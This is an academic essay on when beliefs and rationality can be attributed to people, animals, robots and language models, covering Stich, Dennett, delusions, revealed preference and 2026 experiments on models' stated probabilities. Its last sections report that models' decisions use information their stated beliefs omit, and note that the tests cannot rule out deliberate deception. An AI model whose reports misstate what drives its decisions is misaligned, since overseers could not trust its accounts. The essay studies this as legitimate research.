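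Another of his examples is an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his spacecraft into a spin. Perhaps the on-board computer was down and he made a mistake when he worked out the setting by hand. Or perhaps he could see an asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. In both explanations, the astronaut has beliefs from which he fails to draw the right conclusion. If we could attribute beliefs only to agents who believed everything that followed from their beliefs, we would have to reject both explanations without looking at the evidence.

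Stich says the same about desires. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a bar and eats it. Brown collects spiders and spends his holiday hunting for one in the Nevada desert, although he dislikes hot weather and doesn't find spiders pretty. Stich thinks Smith's desire is irrational and Brown's isn't. But it would be odd to say that Brown *ought* to want the spider, so Dennett's rule of attributing the desires an agent ought to have fails for both men. Neither example counts against the weaker assumption that people maximise expected utility, since that assumption doesn't restrict what they want. Brown maximises if he values the spider more than he minds the heat, and Smith does too if he prefers having both the chocolate and the hives to having neither.

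We also need to describe faulty reasoning when we decide whom to blame. Suppose Oscar is an engineer whose job is to halt any operation that might cause an explosion. After an explosion, an expert testifies that Oscar's data entailed a certain equation, which any competent safety engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble. Oscar replies that nobody could have known at the time that the data entailed the equation, because a mathematician proved the necessary theorem only six months later. Otto has a simpler job, for which he has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if the red light flashes. When it flashes, he does nothing. He later says that he saw the light and remembered the instruction, but it never occurred to him to order an evacuation.

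Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed. We excuse Oscar, but we find Otto's story so hard to accept that we suspect he was asleep or had a sinister motive. Both fall short of deductive closure, so requiring it can't distinguish between them. Stich thinks the difference is that we can easily imagine making Oscar's mistake but can't imagine making Otto's.

### Experiments on reasoning

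Many mistakes in reasoning are regular enough for psychologists to predict. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) describes several experiments, beginning with the selection task that Peter Wason devised and studied with Philip Johnson-Laird. In one version, four cards show A, B, 2 and 3. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has an even number on the other.

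The correct answer is A and 3, because an odd number behind the A or an A behind the 3 would show that the rule is false. Nothing behind the 2 could show this, because the rule allows other letters to have even numbers behind them. In a version with circles instead of letters and numbers, only 5 of 128 university students chose correctly. The most common mistakes were equivalent to choosing A alone or choosing both A and 2. Some people who had chosen only the equivalent of A then saw what was behind the equivalent of 3. They agreed that it proved the rule false, but still insisted that they had needed to look only at the card they had chosen.

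People did much better with a more familiar rule. Of 24 people asked which envelopes to turn over to check that every sealed one had a fivepenny stamp, 22 chose correctly.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found another regular mistake when they gave people descriptions of someone's personality. If the description suggested a Republican but not a lawyer, people thought he was more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer. He can't be, since every Republican lawyer is a lawyer. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people judge how closely the description fits each stereotype and average the results. If people put the chance that he is a lawyer at 10 per cent and a Republican at 80 per cent, averaging gives 45 per cent for a Republican lawyer, but the correct figure can't exceed 10 per cent.

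In a third set of experiments, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and their colleagues asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, and told them that they were doing well, badly or about average. The experimenters had decided in advance what to tell each person. They later explained this and even showed people the instruction sheet. But people told they were doing well still rated their own ability much higher than the average group did, and people told they were doing badly still rated it lower.

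Psychologists describe all these results in terms of beliefs, saying that one person believed he needed to turn over only the A, or that another still believed she was good at spotting fake notes. Stich points out that if we could attribute beliefs only to fully rational agents, these descriptions would be incoherent, and nobody would need an experiment to refute them. But the experiments don't show that we could attribute beliefs to people who reasoned badly about everything. The psychologists took for granted that people understood the instructions, could read the cards and wanted to get the answer right.

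### Dennett's reply

In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett replied to Stich that cases of irrationality "defy description in ordinary terms of belief and desire". Suppose a boy sells us lemonade for 12 cents, takes our quarter, and gives us a dime and a penny in change. We expect him to be surprised when we point out the mistake, because he believed he had given the right change. But he also knows what each coin is worth and what the lemonade costs. Dennett thought that no complete list of the boy's beliefs would make sense of his mistake. To explain it, we would have to know how he does sums, which is a matter for the design stance.

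This may be right about the step where the boy went wrong. "He forgot to carry the one" describes a fault in his calculation, which need not come from a further belief. But we can still attribute beliefs to him. He handed over 11 cents because he wanted to give the right change and believed that 11 cents was correct, and the same belief explains why he will apologise.

Dennett used "rational" as "a general-purpose term of cognitive approval", and denied that it meant either deductive closure or consistency. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) points out that when Dennett asked himself what rationality was, he answered, "I don't say." Dennett thought that methods of reasoning had to work only most of the time, in the situations where people used them. By this standard the boy is rational, and perhaps most people who fail the selection task are too.

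The reply protects the assumption of rationality from Stich's examples by making it less informative. If "rational" meant maximising expected utility, we could derive predictions from the assumption and test them. If it means only that we approve of how someone thinks, two observers who both assume that an agent is rational may expect it to do different things without either misapplying the assumption. Dennett could say that observers usually agree about what it makes sense to do. They do agree about the mouse with a cat on one side and cheese on the other, but that wouldn't help us to predict which cards people will choose.

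Stich had considered loosening the assumption in a more definite way, by counting as rational whatever ways of thinking natural selection has favoured. Evolved creatures would then be rational by definition, except when something went wrong, but we could no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what to expect of them. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or drink with a distinctive flavour, then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided that flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect when up to 12 hours had passed between the food and the radiation. The rats behaved as if they believed that the food had made them ill. This was false in the laboratory, and Stich suspects that such beliefs would often be false in the wild, where many illnesses don't come from food. The habit may still have helped rats to survive, but nobody could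 have predicted it just by asking what it would be rational for a rat to believe.

Stich prefers what he calls Dennett's soft line. On this approach, we start with a theory of ideally rational agents, then construct theories of imperfect ones, with limited memories or missing rules of inference, and find out which best predicts a particular person or species. In 1971 Dennett doubted that any particular level of permitted error could be justified, and compared setting one to adding a chess rule that allows up to a certain number of illegal moves per game. Ten years later he accepted that people correct their attributions using what they have learned about one another's habits, but insisted that the underlying framework was normative. The soft line lets us attribute beliefs to the astronaut and the boy without difficulty. It gives rationality a special place in constructing theories, but gives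 up the claim that agents must be rational to have beliefs.

### Explaining behaviour by faulty rules

Defenders of the assumption sometimes say that an apparently irrational person had good reasons for reasoning as he did. Grüne-Yanoff denies that the rules of reasoning we attribute to people have to be valid, and he gives three cases in which he thinks we can explain what people do without appealing to such reasons.

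His first case is the selection task. He takes the most common choice to be A alone, and explains it by saying that people use modus ponens but neglect modus tollens, the rule for inferring "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q". They conclude from the A that there should be an even number behind it, and check, but they don't conclude from the 3 that there should be no A behind it, so they have nothing to check.

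This doesn't explain why other people choose A and 2. We could say that they also affirm the consequent, and so expect an A behind the 2. The envelopes are harder to explain, because someone who always neglected modus tollens wouldn't think to check the envelope with the wrong stamp. We would have to say that people use modus tollens for stamps but not for letters and numbers. Grüne-Yanoff allows such narrow rules, but they would be of little help in predicting what people will do with a new set of cards.

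In his second case, someone who speaks English competently sees that something is so and says that it isn't. Suppose a man looks out at the rain and says that it isn't raining. We then learn that he believes rain will stop a cricket match he badly wants to go ahead. If he often does this kind of thing, we can attribute to him the rule of believing that p is false when p would lead to something he doesn't want. No theory of reasoning recommends this rule, and other people could easily exploit a man who followed it. But attributing it to him explains what he says and lets us predict what he will deny next.

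The third case is breastfeeding in Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which John Knodel and Étienne van de Walle described in a 1967 study. In the south, women in the same village mostly did the same thing, but the proportion of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions. More infants died where fewer mothers breastfed. The customs dated from before the sixteenth century. Grüne-Yanoff says that villagers could presumably have seen that more infants survived elsewhere, but they copied their neighbours. He attributes to them a rule by which they go directly from believing that other women do something to intending to do it themselves.

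Some women may have had better reasons. One who moved to Bavaria from northern Germany and breastfed her child was condemned and threatened, so giving in could have been rational. Grüne-Yanoff thinks such cases were too rare to explain the whole pattern. Mothers may also have believed that the local custom was best for their babies because everyone they trusted followed it. That belief would have been false, but acting on it would have been sensible. The statistics fit either explanation, so this case is weaker evidence than the other two that we can explain people's actions without treating them as rational. The rule also leaves out preferences. It explains why a woman did what her neighbours did, but it implies that she would have done so whatever she wanted for her child.

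### The intelligibility requirement

Grüne-Yanoff's intelligibility requirement is that an explanation must make it intelligible how the agent's beliefs and desires led to the intention to act. To meet it, a rule must be general, must not let the agent infer everything, must draw its conclusions only from attitudes we have attributed to the agent, and must lead to whatever we want to explain.

Prior's "tonk" meets every condition except the ban on inferring everything. We could say that a woman took her umbrella because she believed it would rain and reasoned with "tonk", but we could have offered the same explanation if she had left it at home or given it away.

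The wishful thinker's rule may also let him infer anything. Suppose the man believes that rain will stop the cricket and that dry weather will ruin his crops, and he can't bear either prospect. Following his rule, he concludes both that it isn't raining and that it is. If he also reasons by classical logic, he can infer anything from this contradiction. We could avoid the problem by saying that he denies whatever would lead to the worse outcome, or that he doesn't draw arbitrary conclusions from contradictions. Either way, we have to check his rules together with his beliefs, because the problem may not come from any single rule.

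Grüne-Yanoff also says that it is meaningless to attribute a belief and its negation to an agent at the same time. So his account still requires some consistency, which a defender of the rationality assumption might call a small amount of rationality. Grüne-Yanoff would reply, as he does about generality, that this is a condition on the theory and not on the agent. But the condition also means that the theory cannot describe someone who really holds both beliefs.

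### Attributing beliefs to robots

People can also differ in the rules they attribute to machines. Datteri considers a robot vacuum cleaner that turns towards the kitchen when its battery light comes on. An observer might attribute to it the desire to recharge and the belief that its docking station is in the kitchen. To predict what it will do next, she must add something about how its beliefs and desires affect its behaviour or its other beliefs. Datteri's possibilities include:

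- It does whatever is most rational given its beliefs and desires.
- It does whatever is least rational given them.
- If it wants to recharge and believes that the docking station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room.
- If it believes b, and believes that if a then b, it comes to believe a.

An observer adopts the intentional stance in Dennett's sense only if she assumes that the robot does what is most rational. Following the rule about turning towards a room is also sensible for the robot, but an observer can use the rule without noticing this. Datteri suggests calling this second observer's attitude a mentalistic design stance, because she attributes beliefs and desires to the robot but expects them to work mechanically. If somebody shut the kitchen door, an observer who assumed rationality might expect the robot to look for another way in, whereas one who relied on the rule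 would expect only that it would turn towards the kitchen.

The idea of a robot that does the least rational thing needs more support than Datteri gives it. An agent that always chose the option with the lowest expected utility would make the same choices as one with the opposite preferences that always chose the highest. If the vacuum cleaner avoided its docking station whenever its battery ran low, we could say it wanted to recharge and acted irrationally, but we could equally say it wanted to run down. We would need evidence beyond these choices to prefer the first description. An observer can believe an agent is irrational throughout, as Datteri says, but this doesn't show that the agent's behaviour could give her a reason to believe it.

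Datteri also argues that observers can attribute rationality to a system without attributing beliefs to it. In rational analysis, a term from the psychologist John Anderson, a researcher specifies a system's goal, environment and computational limits, then works out which behaviour would best achieve the goal under those conditions. For example, a researcher can predict a thermostat's behaviour from its goal of keeping a room within a certain temperature range, without supposing that the thermostat wants anything.

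If attributing beliefs and desires to a robot is independent of attributing rationality to it, experiments that measure only one can't show whether people adopt the intentional stance. Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019) developed the questionnaire that Datteri considers perhaps the most advanced. It presents 34 scenarios in which a humanoid robot called iCub does simple things with people and objects, and respondents choose between a description in terms of mental states and one without them. Other researchers have asked how much a robot's face looks as if it has a mind. Datteri objects that answers to these questions don't show whether people expect a robot to act sensibly on the beliefs and desires they attribute to it. For example, a pedestrian may think that an autonomous car wants to avoid hurting her and still doubt that it will stop at the crossing.

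Psychologists have tested expectations of this kind without robots. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-old infants a circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle. When the experimenters removed the barrier, the infants looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight to the other one. This suggests that they expected it to take the efficient path. Researchers could test adults similarly by blocking a robot's path and asking them what it will do.

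### How little reasoning is enough

If an agent made no inferences at all, we couldn't explain anything it did by its beliefs. Cherniak illustrates this with the theory that a person believes exactly those statements he would affirm. Suppose a man affirms that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. He knows he is standing below the dam, and he doesn't want to drown. If believing a statement required only affirming it, he might never conclude that the dam would break, and we would have no reason to expect him to run.

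Cherniak requires an agent to make only some of the sound inferences that would help it get what it wants, since nobody could make them all. Someone who spent his time inferring "p and p" from p, then "p and p and p", would not qualify, although each inference is valid. An agent must also eliminate some of the inconsistencies among its beliefs, but not necessarily all. Trying to eliminate every one would itself be irrational, because an agent has limited time and usually has more urgent things to do.

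This leaves Dennett's question of how much error to allow. Cherniak answers that we can use findings from psychology about which inferences people find difficult and what they are likely to have in mind, so the level need not be arbitrary. Suppose a man believes that playing the trumpet will anger his landlord. If he is thinking about this while he plays, we expect him to conclude that the landlord will be angry. His failure to conclude this is less surprising if the landlord hasn't crossed his mind. Similarly, people can hold inconsistent beliefs for years if they recall them on different occasions and never compare them. On this view, failing to draw an inference counts against attributing a belief only to the extent that the inference would have been easy for that agent.

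In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Jago thinks Dennett's method of starting with perfect rationality and revising downwards can't be made precise. One measure of how far to revise, based on work by the logician Jaakko Hintikka, is how deeply words like "every" and "some" can be nested in a sentence before the agent gets confused. But this measure still treats agents as perfect reasoners about sentences that contain no such words. It also assumes they are equally competent in every subject, whereas a mathematician may prove a difficult theorem and miss an easy consequence of it.

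Jago recommends adding inferences instead. We begin with what the agent says, what her actions show that she accepts, and what she has directly observed. We then choose the rules of inference she uses and let her apply them a limited number of times. Suppose a woman sees black clouds and believes that if there are black clouds, it will rain; that if it rains, the cricket will be off; and that if the cricket is off, the pub will be quiet. She needs one inference to conclude that it will rain, two to conclude that the cricket will be off, and three to conclude that the pub will be quiet. If she picks up her umbrella and cancels a lift to the match, we need to attribute only two inferences to her, and we have no reason to say that she believes the pub will be quiet.

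The number of inferences depends on what we want to explain, so Jago doesn't have to find one level of rationality for everybody. He admits that a fixed number would make the woman equally good at reasoning about every subject, and suggests ignoring chains of inference that leave the topic. A further problem is that he counts her as believing whatever she could infer within the limit by any route. Suppose the limit is two inferences and rain would also soak her washing. She could reach the conclusion about the cricket or the one about the washing in two steps, but reaching both would take three. Jago would still count her as believing both. His method seems to describe what she is in a position to conclude, which may be more than she has concluded.

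Stich's standard for attributing beliefs doesn't require a theory of good reasoning. On his view, when we say that someone believes it will rain, we mean that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "it will rain" sincerely. The states are similar partly in the inferences they lead to. We can still attribute beliefs to someone who makes familiar mistakes, because we make them too, but if her inferences are very unlike ours, we can no longer tell what she believes. How similar the states must be depends on the conversation. A murderer and a man who read about the murder in a newspaper can both believe that a Frenchman committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, even though they draw different conclusions from it.

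The standards disagree about some unusual agents:

| Agent | Cherniak | Jago | Stich | Grüne-Yanoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always affirms the consequent and makes no sound inferences | No beliefs | Has beliefs, if we include the rule | Has beliefs only if we can imagine reasoning this way | We can explain it by its beliefs |
| Infers only "p and p", "p and p and p", and so on | No beliefs | Has at least the beliefs it starts with | Probably no beliefs we could describe | Its inferences explain no actions |
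| Has consistent beliefs and sees at once all that follows from them | Has beliefs | Has beliefs, with no limit on inferences | Doubtful, since it is so unlike us | We can explain it by its beliefs |

The last row is awkward for Stich. An agent that reasoned much better than we do might be hard for us to interpret, but it would be strange if this meant that it had no beliefs. Stich could reply that it has states very like beliefs and that we lack the words to say what they are about. He thinks Dennett faces a worse problem, since we often have no idea what an agent ought to believe. When a frog flicks its tongue at a fly, it isn't clear whether the frog ought to believe that there is an insect there, or some food, or only that something tasty will follow.

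Language models often give conflicting answers, and the philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a weak standard for them, on which a core of consistency is enough for attributing beliefs. Suppose that a model answers that Paris is the capital of France however we ask, and relies on this when it plans a journey, but gives various dates for a minor battle depending on how we phrase the question. We could attribute a belief about Paris to it and none about the battle. The standard would exclude a model that contradicted itself about everything, but it doesn't by itself specify how large the core must be. It also differs from Cherniak's condition, which requires an agent to *remove* some of its inconsistencies, because a model might have a large core of consistent answers and never correct any of the others.

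### Delusions

Delusions test these standards because they combine apparently sincere assertion with very bad reasoning. People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. They usually can't explain how this happened, and evidence doesn't persuade them otherwise. Some treat the supposed impostor with suspicion or even violence. Others keep living with them peacefully and don't look for the person they say is missing.

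Stich's standard suggests that we can't say what such people believe, since few of us can imagine reasoning as they do. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti disagrees. In *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), she argues that irrationality gives us no reason to deny that delusions are beliefs:

- People who deny that delusions are beliefs point out that they fit badly with a person's other beliefs, resist evidence and often fail to guide action.
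- Many ordinary beliefs, such as superstitions and prejudices, have the same faults.
- Nobody denies that these are beliefs.
- Therefore, these faults don't show that delusions are not beliefs.

The suicide-note experiment supports her claim about ordinary beliefs. People kept believing in their own ability after seeing proof that their scores were invented, and nobody suggests that they only seemed to believe in it.

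One reply is that delusions have these faults to a much greater degree, and often all of them at once. A superstitious man, for example, at least avoids black cats fairly regularly. Bortolotti's argument shows that no single fault rules out belief, but an accumulation of them might. Eric Schwitzgebel responded to her along these lines in *Mad Belief?* (2012). He thinks that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and feel in the ways we associate with that belief. A man who insists that his wife is an impostor but calmly eats dinner with her has some of these dispositions and lacks others, so Schwitzgebel would say it is not quite right either to call this a belief or to deny that it is one.

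Others attribute a state other than belief. The philosopher Gregory Currie suggested that people with delusions imagine something and mistake this for believing it. This would explain why a man who says his wife is missing doesn't go to the police, since we don't usually act on what we imagine. It fits less well with a man who locks his bedroom door every night because of a delusion about his wife. The psychiatrist German Berrios took a stronger view, describing delusions as empty speech acts that express no belief, so the locked door would need some other explanation.

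Cherniak's standard allows for both kinds of patient. The man who locks his door makes at least one easy and useful inference from the claim that a stranger is living in his house, and he acts on it, even though he doesn't look for his wife. If another man only repeats the claim, and it doesn't affect where he sleeps, whom he trusts or what he says about his marriage, attributing the belief to him would explain only his repeating it.

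## Measuring how close an agent comes to rational choice

Cherniak's and Stich's standards concern whether an agent has beliefs at all. Two quite different methods measure how close an agent's choices come to rational ones. Economists check whether the choices are consistent with one another. A newer method, which researchers have used on language models, is to infer an agent's degree of belief from some of its responses and check how well this predicts the others.

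### Revealed preference and Afriat's index

Suppose a woman spends £10 a week on fruit. One week, apples cost £2 and pears £1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. The next week, apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears.

| | 4 apples and 2 pears | 2 apples and 4 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (apples £2, pears £1) | £10, bought | £8 |
| Week 2 (apples £1, pears £2) | £8 | £10, bought |

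In week 1 she could have bought the second basket for £8 and spent the other £2 on more fruit. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must prefer the first basket to the second. By the same reasoning, her choice in week 2 implies that she prefers the second basket to the first.

Economists say that a basket is revealed preferred to another if the buyer chose it when the other cost no more. If she chose A when she could have had B, and B when she could have had C, then A is also revealed preferred to C through a chain. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out conflicts like the one above. It requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, then A was not cheaper than B when she bought B. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies this axiom exactly when there is a utility function, on which more is better,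 that makes every choice the best she could afford. Unlike Savage's representation theorem, Afriat's theorem does not involve degrees of belief.

A buyer either satisfies the axiom or violates it, so Afriat later proposed an index of how close she comes to satisfying it. To calculate it, we multiply her budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and count her as preferring what she bought only to baskets that cost no more than this reduced budget. The index is the largest e at which her choices don't conflict. If e is 0.9, the reduced budget is £9, and her choices still conflict, because each basket cost only £8 when she bought the other. If e is 0.8, the other basket would have used up the whole reduced budget of £8, leaving nothing for more fruit, so we can treat her as indifferent between the two. Her index is therefore 0.8. We could also say she wasted up to 20 per cent of her money, since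 in week 1 she paid £10 for one basket when the basket she later chose over it cost £8.

The index depends on the worst conflict, not on how many there are. If she made this mistake once in a year of otherwise consistent shopping, her index would still be 0.8.

### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used the index in a large experiment on decisions under risk. The participants were 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands, and each made 25 decisions online. Each time, the participant divided points between two accounts by choosing a spot on a line. On some lines, giving up one point in one account added much more than one point to the other. The computer would then pick one account, with equal chances, and the participant would get only the points in that account. Each participant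 received €0.25 a point for one of the 25 decisions.

The average index was 0.881, so on average we would have to shrink a participant's budgets by about 12 per cent to remove all the conflicts. Choi and colleagues compare this with an earlier laboratory experiment, in which 93 students and staff at Berkeley each made 50 such decisions and averaged 0.954. In the Dutch panel, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than people with high incomes, and older people 5.1 points lower than younger people.

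People with higher scores also tended to be richer. Among households with similar incomes and education, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. This is only a correlation, but it changed little when Choi and colleagues controlled for factors such as income in earlier years. The correlation gives some reason to think that the index measures something that also affects decisions outside the experiment.

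Someone who chose at random would score well above 0, so an average of 0.881 doesn't mean that people are 88 per cent rational. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, which used the same index to study how physicians share money, reports an average of 0.60 for 25,000 simulated people who picked a random point on each line. This is only a rough benchmark for the Dutch panel, because random choosers score higher when they make fewer decisions or when the lines rarely cross.

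In the fruit example, a random chooser would usually satisfy the axiom. If the woman can buy fractions of a fruit, her choices conflict only if she buys more than 3⅓ apples in week 1 and more than 3⅓ pears in week 2. She can afford at most 5 apples in week 1, so someone who picked a random point on the budget line would buy more than 3⅓ a third of the time. The same goes for pears in week 2. Random choices would therefore violate the axiom one time in nine. If her income had doubled in week 2 and prices had stayed the same, nobody who spent all their money could have violated it.

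A high pass rate therefore means little unless we know how hard the test was. *For Love or Reward?*, a study of giving, found that about 91 per cent of people satisfied the axiom when their choices affected their parents, and 89 per cent when their choices affected strangers. To check that the test was not too easy, the study calculated predictive success, which is the share of people who passed minus the share of all possible choices that would pass. In the fruit example, a 91 per cent pass rate would give a predictive success of only 0.02. The study's tests were more demanding, and it concludes that its pass rates are not due to a weak test.

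### Consistent choices and absurd beliefs

Passing a demanding test still doesn't show that someone chooses sensibly. Suppose one account is blue and the other red, and a man always puts all his points in blue. On one line he can have 40 points in blue or 80 in red. He takes the 40, although the computer is equally likely to pick either account. His index is 1, because his choices maximise a utility function that counts only blue points.

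We could say that he likes blue points for their own sake, or that he wants money like everyone else but is certain the computer will pick blue, despite having read that the chances are equal. His choices are best on either reading, so we can't use the index to determine whether he has a strange preference or an absurd belief.

Choi and colleagues regard consistency as necessary but not sufficient for good decisions, so they added a second test. They paired every decision with its mirror image, in which the two accounts are swapped. Someone who thinks the accounts are equally likely and cares only about the money should make the mirror-image choice. For the man, that would mean putting 40 points in red on a line that offered 80 in blue. This conflicts with his original choice, because each time he could have had 40 points in the other account for half the price, and his index for the pair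 is 0.5. When they combined everyone's choices with their mirror images, the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 29 people chose the same end of the line almost every time, so most of the fall must have come from less extreme cases.

The second test counts against the man only on the assumption that he ought to believe what the instructions said about the chances. Dennett makes the same kind of assumption when he attributes to an agent the beliefs it ought to have, and it doesn't follow from consistency alone.

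A person can also score 1 by following a rule that has little to do with preferences. Someone who always puts the same number of points in both accounts chooses as an extremely cautious person would, but he may do so because the graph confuses him and the middle is easy to find. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose consistently because they have adopted a simple rule, in which case the preferences their choices reveal may not be their real ones.

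On the other hand, the choices of someone with a low score may be easy to explain. The woman who bought the fruit spent £8 of her £10 on the dearer kind both times, perhaps because she believes dearer fruit is fresher. If so, she wanted the fresher fruit in both weeks, and only her belief about which kind was fresher changed. We could then predict what she would buy at new prices, and what she would do if the shopkeeper told her all the fruit had arrived that morning. Her choices count as inconsistent on the index because baskets are compared by how many apples and pears they contain, on the assumption that nothing else affecting her preferences has changed.

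### Two conditions on a reported belief

To find out whether a belief explains someone's choices, we need evidence about the belief as well as the choices. One source of evidence about the belief is what the person says. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models how likely a patient was to have a condition, and separately asked them to diagnose the same patient. The researchers then tested whether the reported probabilities could be the beliefs behind the decisions.

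The first condition is that the report must include everything the agent knows about the outcome and uses in its decision. Suppose a doctor says that each of 100 patients has a 30 per cent chance of an illness, and treats 50 of them. If 30 patients turn out to be ill and her report was complete, we would expect about 15 of them to be among those she treated. If 22 of them were, she must have used knowledge that she left out of her report.

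The second condition is that decisions must change in the right direction as the reported belief changes. When an agent thinks an illness is more likely, it should shift towards actions that it values more if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. With only two actions, the probability of choosing one of them must not fall as the reported probability of illness rises. With more actions, a shift towards one makes others less likely, so the condition applies to all the actions together.

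Yamin and colleagues derive both conditions from an account of choice less demanding than expected utility theory. An agent chooses each action with some probability, and these probabilities maximise expected utility minus a penalty. The penalty can represent many departures from the best choice. For example, one penalty produces the softmax rule, which makes better options more likely but not certain to be chosen, and another makes the agent reluctant to depart from a habit.

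Under the second kind of penalty, an agent can usually make the worse choice. In the first umbrella case, with a 0.6 chance of rain, taking the umbrella had an expected utility of 5 and leaving it had an expected utility of 4. Suppose a woman with these utilities habitually takes an umbrella one day in ten. On a standard version of the penalty, we multiply the odds given by her habit, 1 to 9, by e raised to the difference in expected utility. The difference is 1, so she takes the umbrella with probability 0.23 and leaves it behind on 77 per cent of such days, although taking it would be better. If her degree of belief in rain were 0.9, the difference would be 4 and the probability of taking it would be 0.86. Her belief affects her choices in a regular way, so she meets both conditions.

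An agent can also meet the conditions while choosing badly every time, because Yamin and colleagues make no assumption about which outcomes an agent prefers. A woman who took her umbrella only when her degree of belief in rain passed 0.9 would meet the conditions, and we could not tell from them whether she was choosing badly or really hated carrying it. Even a man who took his umbrella only when he was confident of sunshine would meet them, because his choices fit a preference for carrying an umbrella in the sun.

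They do require, however, that an agent's utilities can depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill, not on the rest of the evidence about the patient. Otherwise we could explain any set of decisions by saying that, for each patient, the doctor preferred whatever she did, which would make her beliefs irrelevant. This is the same trick as including the date in every outcome so that no two choices can conflict.

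The experiment covered four medical tasks, each with 200 cases, and four language models (counting GPT-5 twice, with high and minimal reasoning). In all 16 combinations of task and model, the models' decisions contained information about the patients' condition that their reports had left out. Yamin and colleagues measured this by predicting the patient's condition from the report alone and then from the report and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the error by an average of 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. On the second condition, decisions clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations. The evidence was weaker in six, and in one they moved in the wrong direction.

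The reported probabilities were also not always consistent with each other. The chance a model gave for a condition often differed from the weighted average of the chances it gave after learning one more fact about the patient. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. So a reported belief can guide an agent's decisions fairly well even when the agent's beliefs as a whole violate the laws of probability.

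Passing both tests doesn't prove that a report is accurate. Suppose a doctor always reports half the probability she believes, so that 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Patients she thinks have different risks still get different reports, and she still acts more readily when the reported number is higher. She looks just like a doctor who believes the reported numbers and worries more about missing an illness. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove the report than to confirming it, and note that their tests would not rule out deliberate deception.

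### One hidden number and sixteen questions

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead treated a reported probability as only one sign of a belief, along with everything else a model does. For each case they inferred a single hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted responses they had set aside.

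They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's details and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to find out who is secretly a werewolf, and considered whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and considered which of two groups would have the higher average result. Every case had two possible states, such as the patient having the disease or not having it.

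Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case:

| Kind of question | Number | Example for a kidney patient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | Give the chance of disease as a number from 0 to 1 |
| Five-point scale | 2 | Choose an answer from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the chance of disease is at least 20 per cent |
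| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not |
| Stated costs | 4 | Decide whether to screen if missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

An agent that maximises expected points or minimises expected cost should give the same answer to all of the last three examples. If p is its degree of belief, the bet has an expected value of 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.2. The other versions of these questions used thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 per cent.

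A hidden number could explain all the responses without having anything to do with belief. Suppose we recorded 13 yes-or-no answers as a string of ones and zeros and put a decimal point in front. The result would be a number between 0 and 1 that encodes every answer, even if the model had answered at random. Smolin and Wilder therefore had to restrict how responses could depend on the hidden number.

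They adapted the two conditions from Yamin and colleagues. The first now requires the hidden number to carry all the information that the responses to a case share. Suppose this number, the model's degree of belief, is 0.15 for each of two patients. Once we know this, learning that the model recommended screening for only one of them shouldn't help us predict which of the two it will bet on. Any remaining differences must be chance variation in separate answers.

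The second condition is that the probability of a "yes" must rise with the hidden number. Their formula can be written in terms of odds. If z is the hidden number and t is the point at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, then:

odds of yes = (odds of z ÷ odds of t)^b

Here b is a positive number that measures how sharply the answers switch around t. Suppose the umbrella woman with a threshold of 0.9 sometimes wavers, and b is 3. A degree of belief of 0.9 means odds of 9, and 0.8 means odds of 4. At 0.8, her odds of taking the umbrella are therefore (4 ÷ 9)³, a probability of about 8 per cent. At 0.95, the probability is about 90 per cent.

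The formula rules out the decimal code. As the code rises from 0.011 to 0.100, the first answer changes from no to yes, but the second and third change back to no. If answers can only change from no to yes as the number rises, and each switches sharply at its own point, then 13 questions allow just 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns of answers. If the answers switch gradually, the other patterns can occur, but a good fit becomes much harder to get by accident.

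Still, these restrictions require much less than optimal choice. The formula doesn't fix the value of t. A model told to screen at 20 per cent could switch at 50 per cent and fit the formula perfectly. So could a model that usually switched in the right place but often gave the wrong answer. Since b must be positive, though, the formula doesn't fit a model that becomes less willing to bet on a disease as it grows more confident of it. Here Smolin and Wilder require slightly more than Yamin and colleagues, who would count such a model as having unusual preferences.

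### What the hidden number predicted

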